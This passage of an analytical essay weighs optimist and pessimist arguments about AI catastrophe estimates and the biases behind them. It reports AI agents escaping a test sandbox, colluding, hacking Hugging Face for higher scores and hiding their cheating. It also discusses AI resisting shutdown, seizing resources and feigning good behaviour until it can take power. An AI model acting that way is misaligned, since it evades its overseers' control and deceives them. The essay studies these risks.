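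Two of the five studies by Harris and colleagues also found that people overestimated the likelihood of severe outcomes compared with neutral ones. If that held for AI, a catastrophe would seem more likely because of its severity. Sharot's results would suggest the opposite, so nobody can tell from this research alone which way a technologist's estimate would be wrong.

### Detailed stories

People usually find a story about the future more convincing as it gains detail, even though each added detail could be false. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known example, they described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. 85% of the students they asked thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller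 is also a bank teller.

Some psychologists objected that the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. That can't explain another of Tversky and Kahneman's results, from a 1982 conference of professional forecasters. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. Neither group saw the other's question. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high.

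Here is how the error could affect a forecast about AI. Suppose the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2050 is 5%. In one scenario, an AI deceives its testers, copies itself to computers around the world and shuts down power grids, which leads to the catastrophe. If a fifth of the possible catastrophes would happen in this way, the chance of the scenario is

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1%

A reader who finds the story convincing enough to give it a probability of 8%, but gives an AI catastrophe of any kind only 5%, makes the same mistake as the forecasters.

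The story could still give the reader good reason to raise their p(doom) if it showed them a danger they had not thought of. In that case they should raise the figure for all AI catastrophes to at least 8% as well. They would also have to consider whether each part of the story is plausible and whether the parts depend on each other.

A sceptic can make a related mistake by refuting the story and thinking that the danger has gone. If engineers proved that the power-grid scenario could never happen, the remaining chance of a catastrophe would be

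(0.05 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.04, or 4%

The proof would rule out the most vivid scenario but reduce the risk by only a fifth. The same applies to hopeful forecasts. A detailed forecast that AI will design a drug, get it approved within a year and cure most cancers cannot be more likely than the claim that most cancers will become curable.

### Groups and harsh critics

When people who already lean the same way discuss a question, their views tend to become more extreme, which psychologists call group polarisation. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups of residents from the Colorado cities of Boulder, which is liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is conservative, discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. In anonymous answers afterwards, people from Boulder were more liberal than before on all three subjects, and people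 from Colorado Springs were more conservative. Views within each group also became more alike.

Part of such a shift can be reasonable, because people in a discussion hear evidence that is new to them. But most of it supports one side, and they may count an argument several times because several friends repeat it. Many AI safety researchers know each other and read the same websites, and accelerationists have their own podcasts and group chats. Both communities could therefore become more certain without learning much about AI.

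Predictions about work have the same problem. Buehler and colleagues mention a 1970 study in which teams of engineers consistently underestimated how long power station repairs would take. They also note that groups often make more extreme judgements than individuals. If everyone at a company expects a safety plan to succeed, discussing it may only make them more confident.

Pessimists might also have more influence than they deserve because people admire harsh critics. In 1983 the psychologist Teresa Amabile had people read edited excerpts from published book reviews. The readers thought negative reviewers were more intelligent and expert than positive ones, though also less likeable. This was true even when independent judges had rated the positive review as better.

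Someone who warns that AI will kill everyone might seem cleverer than someone who expects it to go well, but a person who mocks such warnings as science fiction is also a harsh critic and may gain just as much from sounding severe. Amabile's result concerns how people judge an author, and it does not show that sounding clever changes what the author believes.

### Yudkowsky's survey of biases

In a 2008 chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book co-edited by Bostrom, Yudkowsky argued that several well-known cognitive biases lead people to neglect catastrophes. One is judging an event's probability by how easily examples come to mind. When dams prevent small floods, people feel safe and build on the land below, so a big flood does more damage. Nobody can remember human extinction, so people may find it hard to take seriously.

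Another bias he described is scope neglect, or insensitivity to the size of a problem. Researchers asked people how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in ponds of oil. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People may likewise fail to see how much worse it would be for everyone to die than for millions to die.

He also cited a bystander experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 38% of groups of three did. Each person saw the others looking calm and assumed that nothing was wrong. AI researchers who fear a catastrophe but keep quiet at work could reassure each other in the same way.

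Some of the research in Yudkowsky's chapter also gives reason to doubt the pessimists. He warned that the conjunction fallacy makes detailed predictions sound too likely, but added that people tend to underestimate the probability of events that could happen in many different ways, and he thought extinction was one of these. He also described research on overconfidence, in which people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the correct answer and were wrong about 43% of the time. This is a reason to doubt both Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% and LeCun's of effectively zero.

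The chapter is better at explaining why people ignore a danger than how large the danger is. Scope neglect and the bystander effect mainly influence how much people care and what they do, rather than their p(doom). The chapter also has little on the biases that lead people to exaggerate danger, such as dread. Since 2008, films, news reports and real incidents have given people many vivid examples of AI going wrong, which may now push some estimates up by making disaster easier to imagine. Yudkowsky himself advised readers to check an argument for factual errors before looking for psychological errors in the person who made it.

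### Applying these findings to AI

People often expect things to go well for themselves and badly for society. *Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members* notes that people's general expectations can differ from their expectations for themselves. Opinions about AI show a similar difference. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2023, 62% of Americans said that AI would have a major effect on workers in general over the next 20 years, but only 28% expected a major effect on themselves. A major effect could be good or bad, so the gap does not prove that they were optimistic about themselves or pessimistic about others.

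It is hard to say which of these attitudes should influence a p(doom), because extinction would happen to society and to every individual in it. A person could approach the question with the hope they feel about their own life or the gloom they feel about the world. For the head of an AI company, the question is also whether the company's own plans will work, so the research on plans and founders applies more directly to people who build AI than to academics who study it from outside.

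Psychologists call a general, lasting tendency to expect good things "dispositional optimism." They usually measure it with the Life Orientation Test, a short questionnaire with statements such as "In uncertain times, I usually expect the best." In the experiment by Sharot and colleagues, people who scored high on this test showed a weaker response to bad news in one part of the brain. But the experiment had only 19 volunteers, so the comparison between high and low scorers involved very few people.

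People can be too hopeful about some events and too gloomy about others, and *Media intervention program for reducing unrealistic optimism bias* concludes that unrealistic optimism should not be treated as a personality trait. This pattern describes many technologists better than a simple division into cheerful and anxious people does. Buterin expects great things from most technologies but fears AI in particular, and Yudkowsky was once eager to build superintelligence. If a gloomy temperament explained their views on AI, they should be gloomy about other technologies too.

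Some evidence from the public suggests that personality affects fear of AI. In a 2022 study of German and Chinese participants by Cornelia Sindermann and colleagues, people who scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and other unpleasant emotions, also tended to report more fear of AI. The fear score combined responses to three statements, including one that AI will destroy humankind. But agreeing with such a statement is different from estimating its probability, and most of the participants did not build or study AI.

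No published study appears to have compared technologists' dispositional optimism with their p(doom). Researchers who ran a forecasting study of AI risk suspected that personality mattered, but their suspicion is not evidence of how much. Even a correlation of 0.3, which would be fairly strong for a link between personality and an opinion on one subject, would account for only 9% of the variation in technologists' estimates.

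## Arguments for expecting AI to turn out well

An argument can be sound even if people are drawn to it because of their temperament or the shares they own. Optimists about AI appeal to the history of technology, the power of knowledge, the way engineers make AI, competition between developers, and how slowly people adopt new tools.

### The record of technology

The historical argument is the simplest:

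1. New technologies have done much more good than harm.
2. When they turned out to be dangerous, people found countermeasures.
3. Earlier predictions that technology would destroy civilisation were wrong.
4. AI is a new technology, and the fear that it will destroy civilisation resembles those earlier fears.
5. So AI will probably do much more good than harm, and civilisation will survive it.

The ozone layer is a good example of the second premise. In the 1970s and 1980s scientists discovered that chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying it. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals out, and the layer is slowly recovering. Leaded petrol is a less encouraging example. It went on sale in 1923, when doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. Humanity survived the delay because leaded petrol never threatened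 to kill everyone.

For the third premise, optimists can point to a long list of failed predictions of catastrophe. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the things that people expected to end civilisation, with AI as the latest. The essay traces this fear to the years after the First World War. Hardly anyone had felt it during the Industrial Revolution, and the nineteenth-century worry that coal would run out never spread far beyond intellectuals. But after the war, writers all over the West expected the next generation of weapons to destroy civilisation. In a 1930 novel, Olaf Stapledon imagined poison gas killing everyone in Europe.

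These writers were partly right. Some foresaw the bombing of cities, and weapons did become far more destructive. Many also meant their predictions as warnings, and the same fears helped create the League of Nations and a treaty that limited the building of warships. If people act on a warning and the disaster doesn't happen, the warning may have been correct. But the League failed to prevent another world war, and civilisation survived that too, so this defence has its limits.

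Some optimists think the fear of AI has even less basis than those earlier fears did. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, the entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan calls extinction by AI a "made-up risk" that people picked up from science fiction. He ranks it with an alien invasion and contrasts it with real dangers such as biological and nuclear war. But a danger that first appears in fiction can still be real. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one.

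The number of failed predictions also proves less than it seems to. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect of an event that has never happened in n similar cases. If every possible probability seemed equally likely at the start, the chance that it happens next time is

1 / (n + 2)

With five failed apocalypses, the result is 1/7, or about 14%. It would take about a hundred to bring the result down to 1%. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely to begin with would get a lower figure, but most of their optimism would come from that starting point rather than the record. It may also be too early to count some of the predictions as failed, since a nuclear war could still happen.

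A further problem is that people looking back will always find that humanity has survived, whether technology is safe or they have been lucky. An optimist can reply that lesser disasters would leave a record. If technologies often came close to wiping out humanity, history should include several disasters that killed a tenth or a quarter of everyone alive. The Second World War, the deadliest war ever, killed about 3%. The absence of such disasters from technology is decent evidence about most technologies, but a narrow escape may kill nobody. In 1983, a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Nobody died, so death tolls don't reflect how close the world came to war.

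The historical record is most reassuring about technologies whose early failures were survivable. Engineers made flying safe by investigating crashes, and they could do so because each crash left most of the world unharmed. Optimists can reply that people are able to learn from AI's failures in the same way, since the attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and alerted the whole industry. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing supporters of technological progress, argues that new risks usually look a lot like old ones and that the remedies are closer at hand than prophets of catastrophe think. The historical argument is therefore good to the extent that AI's failures grow gradually, but it offers little comfort if the first really serious failure could be fatal to humanity.

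### Problems and knowledge

The duty of optimism that Deutsch invokes in Andreessen's manifesto comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper. Popper stressed that his optimism was not a prediction, so it gives no reason to expect a low p(doom).

Deutsch built a stronger argument on Popper's ideas. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he states what he calls the principle of optimism, that all evils are due to insufficient knowledge. Applied to AI, the argument is:

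1. People can achieve anything that the laws of nature allow, if they have the right knowledge.
2. The laws of nature allow people to build advanced AI and remain safe.
3. People can keep creating knowledge by proposing ideas and correcting their mistakes.
4. So people can learn to build advanced AI safely.

Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, expresses a similar hope in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Enlightened concerns of tomorrow* quotes him as saying that "there is no limit to the betterments we can attain" if people keep using knowledge to help humanity flourish.

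Most pessimists could accept this argument, since its conclusion is only that the problem can be solved, not that people will solve it in time. A modern antibiotic would have cured most victims of the Black Death, but people in the fourteenth century knew far too little to make one, and antibiotics weren't developed for another six hundred years.

A simple model shows what would have to happen for the solution to arrive in time. Suppose that researchers have a constant chance s per year of learning how to control superintelligence, and that companies have a constant chance c per year of building one that would cause a catastrophe if nobody knew how to control it. For small yearly chances, the probability that the solution comes first is about

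s / (s + c)

If s is 5% and c is 10%, the probability is one in three. Doubling the speed of all research doubles both s and c, so the probability stays the same. Faster research raises the probability only if it speeds up safety research more than other research. Halving c while keeping s at 5% raises the probability to one in two.

Deutsch argues that past civilisations fell because they lacked knowledge that would have saved them, and that a society which slows its research will be helpless when an unforeseen danger arrives. He doesn't claim that success is guaranteed. The model leaves out this risk of delay, which is real if AI would help to stop a pandemic or some other disaster. But his reply supports faster research in general, and doesn't show that AI should be developed before anyone knows how to control it.

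Deutsch also thinks nobody can give a meaningful probability to events that depend on knowledge people have yet to create. He raised this objection to the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate that civilisation had about a 50% chance of surviving this century. If Deutsch is right, a p(doom) of zero is as unfounded as one of 99%, and his principle cannot support either.

### Designed, not evolved

LeCun and Pinker argue that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with ambition. In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that intelligence no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. Their reasoning, which Pinker shares, is roughly this:

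1. Humans want power and survival because natural selection favoured ancestors who competed for them.
2. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and it does not bring any particular goals with it.
3. AI does not evolve by natural selection. Engineers make it and decide what it is for.
4. So AI will have no drive for power or survival unless engineers give it one.

Many pessimists accept the second premise, which they call "orthogonality". They deny that the conclusion makes AI safe, because an AI could seek power as a means to some other goal, an idea called "instrumental convergence". When Pinker mocked the fear of an "alpha-male lust for domination" in 2022, readers who discussed the debate in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that he had missed this idea.

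The third premise is also doubtful. Engineers do not write a modern AI's goals into its code. They repeatedly adjust a network of billions of numbers so that the system gets better at predicting text and completing tasks. This is somewhat like breeding animals, since developers reward behaviour without fully knowing what inside the system produces it. The training text is also full of human ambition and deceit. In his interview with Kaplan, Mounk mentions the worry that AI systems might learn how to take over the world from the science fiction in their training data.

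An optimist could accept the comparison with breeding. Dogs descend from wolves, and most dogs are friendly because people chose which ones to breed. Similarly, developers can reward AI for being honest and accepting correction. But they also reward it for succeeding at tasks, which can conflict with those goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment. Mounk says they escaped to look for solutions and other hints that would help them do well on the test.

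A Breakthrough Journal article finds little evidence that these agents acted of their own volition, but notes that they violated instructions, broke into outside databases and covered up their cheating. The agents hacked another company just to get a better test score, so LeCun and Pinker may be right that AI has no love of power but wrong to find this so reassuring.

### Pinker and Alexander

The most prominent recent argument about these ideas began on 20 September 2026, when Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and popular blogger, challenged Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, refused because he considers such debates a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are preposterous. But according to *哈佛大学心理学家*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, he admitted that he had underestimated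 how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them.

Alexander soon replied, taking Pinker's arguments in order. The first was about intelligence:

1. Doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity, which rises from animals to people to an all-knowing superintelligence.
2. Any intelligent system is really a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and bad at others.
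3. It can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.
4. So nobody should expect AI to become all-knowing just by becoming more intelligent.

Alexander thinks the ordinary sense of "intelligence" is enough. He writes that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if later models keep improving, they will eventually be more intelligent than people. He compares Pinker's argument to a 2017 spoof paper, which argued that machines could never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions. A snake is longer than a person but not as tall, yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than both.

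Alexander also cites research showing that different mental abilities go together in humans. Psychologists call the common factor g, and studies of primates and birds have found something similar. For AI, he cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, Hanania had suggested to Pinker that arguments about g had primed people to imagine one scale of intelligence running across all species and machines.

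Alexander argues more convincingly than Pinker about whether AI will keep improving. He quotes Pinker doubting further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and each time the next models improved. In 2022 the two disagreed about why GPT-3 could not add one trophy to two others. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and they did. A model can still be worse at some tasks than others, but if it keeps improving, it may surpass humans even at its weakest tasks.

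Pinker's third premise is harder to rebut with test scores. Weather is so sensitive to small disturbances that no amount of intelligence would produce a reliable forecast for a particular day three months ahead. A superintelligence that wanted a new weapon or medicine would probably have to run experiments too, which would take time and might reveal what it was doing. These limits are a good reason to doubt stories in which an AI takes over within hours. But an AI could be dangerous without being all-knowing, just as humans drove many other species to extinction with very incomplete knowledge.

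Pinker (2026) continued the exchange on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025. In one of its endings, an AI that seems safe cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker remarks that 2027, the year the forecasters had thought most likely, was only about six weeks away. But the killing in that ending happens in mid-2030, so the end of 2027 will test whether AI can do what the forecasters expected by then, but not whether it will kill people.

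Pinker has long distrusted such stories. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces a statement in which he complained that people who fear AI reason in long abstract chains, adding one dubious assumption after another. His warning is fair, because the probabilities multiply. If each of five steps has a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before, the chance that all five are true is only 17%. But that is close to Alexander's own p(doom) of about 20%, so Alexander can agree that the story is probably false and still be frightened by it.

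Pinker and Alexander are closer on practical matters than their tone suggests. IT之家 reports that Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents seriously, and that he wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight and human control. Alexander also wants better safety research, but unlike Pinker, he wants an international agreement to slow AI down. Such an agreement makes sense if AI has a one-in-five chance of causing extinction, but much less sense if that danger is a fantasy.

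### Many actors

Some optimists expect a superintelligence soon and think that the rest of the world would keep it in check. Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who comments on AI under the name 8teAPi, defended this view in a 2026 debate with Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Even a superintelligence would need data centres and other physical equipment, which take time to build.
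2. Somebody has to pay for that equipment, and there are many competing buyers, companies and AIs.
3. So no single AI can get far enough ahead of the others to take over.

Prakash Narayanan is optimistic even though he expects AI to start improving itself within a year and thinks it may already be smarter than any individual human. He compares the pessimists' scenario to a perpetual motion machine because it seems to him to involve growth without anyone supplying the money and materials. In a debate, he first put his p(doom) at 0%, or perhaps 5% at the high end, and said at another point that he had completely ruled out the death of all humans by 2050.

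He also gives a 5% chance that by 2050 every human body will have been replaced with silicon. He can call this progress, compatible with a p(doom) of zero, if people choose it and their minds live on in the machines, but if the machines merely imitate them, humanity will be extinct.

His first premise is plausible, and if it is true, people will have time to notice trouble. The inference from his second premise to safety is weaker, because rivals can hold each other back without protecting anyone else. A world with many superhuman AIs might be stable for the AIs but terrible for people. The European empires competed fiercely in the nineteenth century and none of them conquered the world, but they still divided Africans' land among themselves.

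Optimists can reply that people would start from a stronger position than this, because they own the data centres, make the laws and run the power stations. AIs that trade with each other might also prefer to keep a system of property and contracts that protects humans too. This is a reasonable hope for the early years, but it becomes weaker as competition encourages people to hand more of this work to AI.

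Craig Kaplan, who has built AI systems since the 1980s, wants to build in protection deliberately, through networks of AIs that check each other's work. In Shapira's interview with him, *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, Kaplan puts his p(doom) at 10% and says he believes such networks could reduce it about a thousandfold. Shapira objected that peaceful AIs might not survive alongside one that wanted to conquer everything.

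An invented example shows what a reduction that large would require. Suppose ten AIs check every plan, and each has a 50% chance of missing a dangerous one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is

0.5^10 ≈ 0.001

If ten AIs check for harmful plans and each independently catches half of them, a 10% risk would fall to about 0.01%. But AIs from rival companies may be more alike than the companies themselves. If all ten have the same blind spot, perhaps because the companies trained them on similar data, they will miss the same plans and the risk will stay near 5%.

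The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to both sides. Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and worked together. This counts against the expectation that a crowd of AIs will police itself. But OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it, so a separate company caught what the developer had missed.

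### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that most people on both sides exaggerate how fast AI will change the world. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare it with electricity and the internet, which were also transformative. "Normal" is their description of today's AI, their prediction for the foreseeable future and their advice on how to treat it. Their case for optimism is roughly this:

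1. A technology changes society when people use it widely, not when a laboratory invents it.
2. Organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are costly, because they have to test it, satisfy regulators and change how they work.
3. So society will have years or decades to discover AI's dangers and adapt.
4. So ordinary methods of making technology safe will probably be enough.

Electricity illustrates the first two premises. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories didn't gain much from electricity until the 1920s, after their owners had rearranged whole buildings around small electric motors. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing new AI methods, building products with them, and the spread of those products. He sees a big gap between a capable model and a useful product, which is why he and Kapoor doubt that people can learn much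 about AI's effect on the economy from high test scores.

*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, as an epidemic's are, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Its author, who writes on Substack as oliviahelens, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether AI will have made the labour market unrecognisable by 2035, but doubts that jobs are the best measure of how much AI will change human life.

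Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims fit the events of 2026 better than others. Their distinction between AI's abilities and its impact has held up fairly well. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic said he believed he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, while working with the company's model Claude. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that nobody had verified the proof, and that Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, responded by warning that "superintelligence is arriving". Even a correct proof would not by itself change how hospitals or power grids work.

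Programming has changed faster than the comparison with electricity would suggest. Singal writes that a large and growing share of programmers now supervise AI agents instead of writing code. Narayanan and Kapoor did expect this shift towards supervising AI, and they can point out that programmers don't need a regulator's permission to try a new tool. In September, OpenAI withheld its latest model over safety concerns, which suggests that safety can still slow adoption.

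The attack on Hugging Face is a much bigger problem for their argument, because the agents were in a training environment and had not yet reached any customer. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect against a system that escapes while its developer is still working on it. Nor does it protect against AI that helps to build its successors, since the laboratory that made the AI is the first to use it. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* notes that Amodei gave both the attack and self-improving AI as reasons for his call to slow down.

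Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the attack was an ordinary security failure that can be remedied with stronger isolation and better monitoring. They may well be right, and this answer fits their advice to make society more resilient instead of taking drastic measures against a superintelligence that may never exist. But somebody has to apply those remedies inside the laboratories before the next failure, even if a hospital might take decades to adopt AI.

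## Arguments for expecting AI to turn out badly, and the burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to learn from AI's failures and fix what went wrong. Pessimists fear a failure that leaves nobody able to fix anything. Their core argument is roughly this:

1. An AI can be extremely intelligent and still have goals that are bad for people.
2. Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gain resources and to avoid being switched off.
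3. An AI much more capable than people could do both against their will.
4. The first time this happened, people might lose the power to correct their mistake.
5. So anyone who builds such an AI before knowing how to control its goals risks an existential catastrophe.

The conclusion is only that there is a risk. Its size depends on how likely each step is, and pessimists disagree about that.

### Intelligence without good goals

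Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the first claim the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An extremely intelligent AI might have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal.

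Bostrom argues that a very intelligent AI could care about something pointless, odd as that seems. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man so indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays that he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because his point holds either way: the man could still be brilliant at arranging for all his agony to fall on Tuesdays. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) gives the example of an AI that tries to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but would not convince it that it should win.

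The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, so it leaves open what goals real AI systems will have. Carlsmith notes that intelligence and good goals might usually go together in practice, even if a system can have one without the other. LeCun and Pinker can accept the thesis and still expect engineers to choose harmless goals. A pessimist therefore also has to show that current training methods do not reliably produce the goals engineers want.

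*Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a LessWrong post about a paper in the philosophy journal *Ratio*, reduces the pessimists' argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligence is possible and would be beyond human control. The second is orthogonality, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. In the paper, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that these premises use "intelligence" in different senses. A machine that surpassed people in every respect could presumably reflect on its goals, whereas orthogonality is plausible only for the narrower skill of achieving them. But that narrower skill may be enough to make AI dangerous. An AI that planned, persuaded and invented better than anyone could take power without questioning its goals, and one that did question them might keep them.

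### Why different goals lead to similar behaviour

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would tend to protect itself, acquire resources and guard its goals against change. He called these tendencies drives and thought they would appear "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals.

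For example, the sand-counter will count no more sand if someone switches it off or changes its goal to counting shells. More cameras and computers would let it count faster. So it has reasons to resist both kinds of interference and to seek more equipment, even without any fear of death or love of power. Bostrom thinks "drive" is a slightly misleading word for this, because most people have good reason to file a tax return but hardly any feel a drive to do it.

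A reason for doing something can also be outweighed. Bostrom points out that an agent might change its own goals to win trust, for example by adopting promise-keeping as a goal in itself so that others will do business with it. His argument for self-preservation also assumes that the agent has a goal that extends into the future. An AI that cares only about finishing a ten-minute task has little reason to keep itself running after that.

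How much power such an AI would seek is a further question. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne expect powerful AI to conflict with people over scarce resources and over attempts to control it. One critic objected that these conflicts may not give an AI reason to destroy humanity. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues doubted that people could deter AIs vastly more powerful than themselves. Without deterrence, much would depend on whether it was easier for the AI to live alongside people or to get rid of them, and instrumental convergence alone does not determine which would be easier.

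### Yudkowsky and Soares's book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, is the best-known version of the argument. Its conclusion is much stronger: superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Kraus (2025) explains their reasoning and his doubts about it in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the website Lawfare.

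Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI to succeed also trains it to want things, in the sense that a chess program "wants" to win. The program protects its queen because that helps it win, whether or not it feels anything. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's wants to be strange. Evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced, yet it left them with a craving for ice cream, which didn't exist when their sense of taste evolved. Training an AI to be helpful might likewise produce goals that look fine in training but turn out very differently in new circumstances.

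Kraus replies that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, run clever tests and make changes. AI developers can do these things, which is a real advantage, but their tests can miss goals that affect behavior only in situations nobody thought to test.

He also suggests using AI to speed up research on alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people cannot tell good solutions from bad ones. That seems too strong, since checking an idea is often easier than coming up with it. Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out an AI that could produce useful ideas without killing anyone.

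Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 fighting a modern army. Part of the AI's advantage would be speed. Carlsmith says neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run at about two billion cycles a second. An AI could also copy itself, and it might gain power peacefully by selling services or paying people to work for it. But Pinker's argument implies that it would still have to wait for experimental results.

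Much of the book is a story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus sees each obstacle that Sable overcomes as a chance to stop it, for example with tighter security at AI companies and laboratories, or with cheaper AI models that read its messages. Sable has to get past every obstacle on any one route to power, so blocking that route requires stopping it only once. But its opponents have to guard every route, because Sable can choose between many.

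Kraus also finds the people in the story implausibly passive. Sable's makers hardly test it for safety, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. The events of 2026 partly support each side. OpenAI's failure to notice the attack on Hugging Face resembled the passivity in the book, but its later decision to withhold a model showed more caution than Sable's makers did.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ought to be full of evidence and is not. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in the answer, but their complaint is partly fair. Comparisons with evolution and cavalry can show how a disaster might happen, but they cannot justify near certainty. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a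 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Even if Yudkowsky is badly overconfident, the danger could still be serious.

### The comparison with other species

Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide. Pessimists infer that if people build something much more intelligent than themselves, human survival will depend on what it decides. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. People have destroyed many species without hating them, often by clearing their habitat for farms, so the comparison also illustrates how an AI could do great harm without malice.

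Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, so greater intelligence does not always bring control. Human power also depends on knowledge that people inherit from others. A person with no education and no help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. A pessimist can answer that AI already inherits this knowledge, because companies train it on human writing.

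The most important difference is that people decide how to train AI, which tests it must pass and what equipment it may use, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved. How much this matters depends on how well people can control the result, which the two sides dispute.

The comparison with animal extinctions cannot give us a probability of extinction by AI either. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's website, rejects using those extinctions as a base rate because they are not evidence about whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it. This seems right, and the same objection applies equally to optimists who cite humanity's survival so far.

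### Whether people would get a second attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence to a space probe. Engineers usually learn from failures, but a probe's faults may appear only when it is too far away to repair, and tests on Earth may not show how it will cope in space. Similarly, developers can safely test an AI that is too weak to take over, but they cannot be sure that the results will hold for one that is strong enough to do so.

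Kraus asks why there should be a clean break between AI that is safe to study and AI that can kill everyone. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, safety methods may need only slight changes too. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that sceptics tend to expect gradual change and think the world is resilient, both of which would make a second attempt at safety more likely if the first failed.

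Carlsmith, though a pessimist in the sense used here, also expects warnings. AIs might steal money or seize infrastructure and be stopped, and governments could then pass laws or ban some systems. He notes that people have refrained from human cloning, largely for ethical reasons, and that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950.

But he thinks correction could fail in several ways. AI might improve so quickly that nobody has time to act on the warnings. Safer systems might cost more or do less, so that careful companies fall behind careless ones. And the most dangerous systems might give no warning, because an AI with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release, until it could seize power without being caught.

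Cappelen and colleagues argue that gradual progress brings repeated danger, because safety research will sometimes lag behind new abilities. Suppose there are 100 such periods, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%

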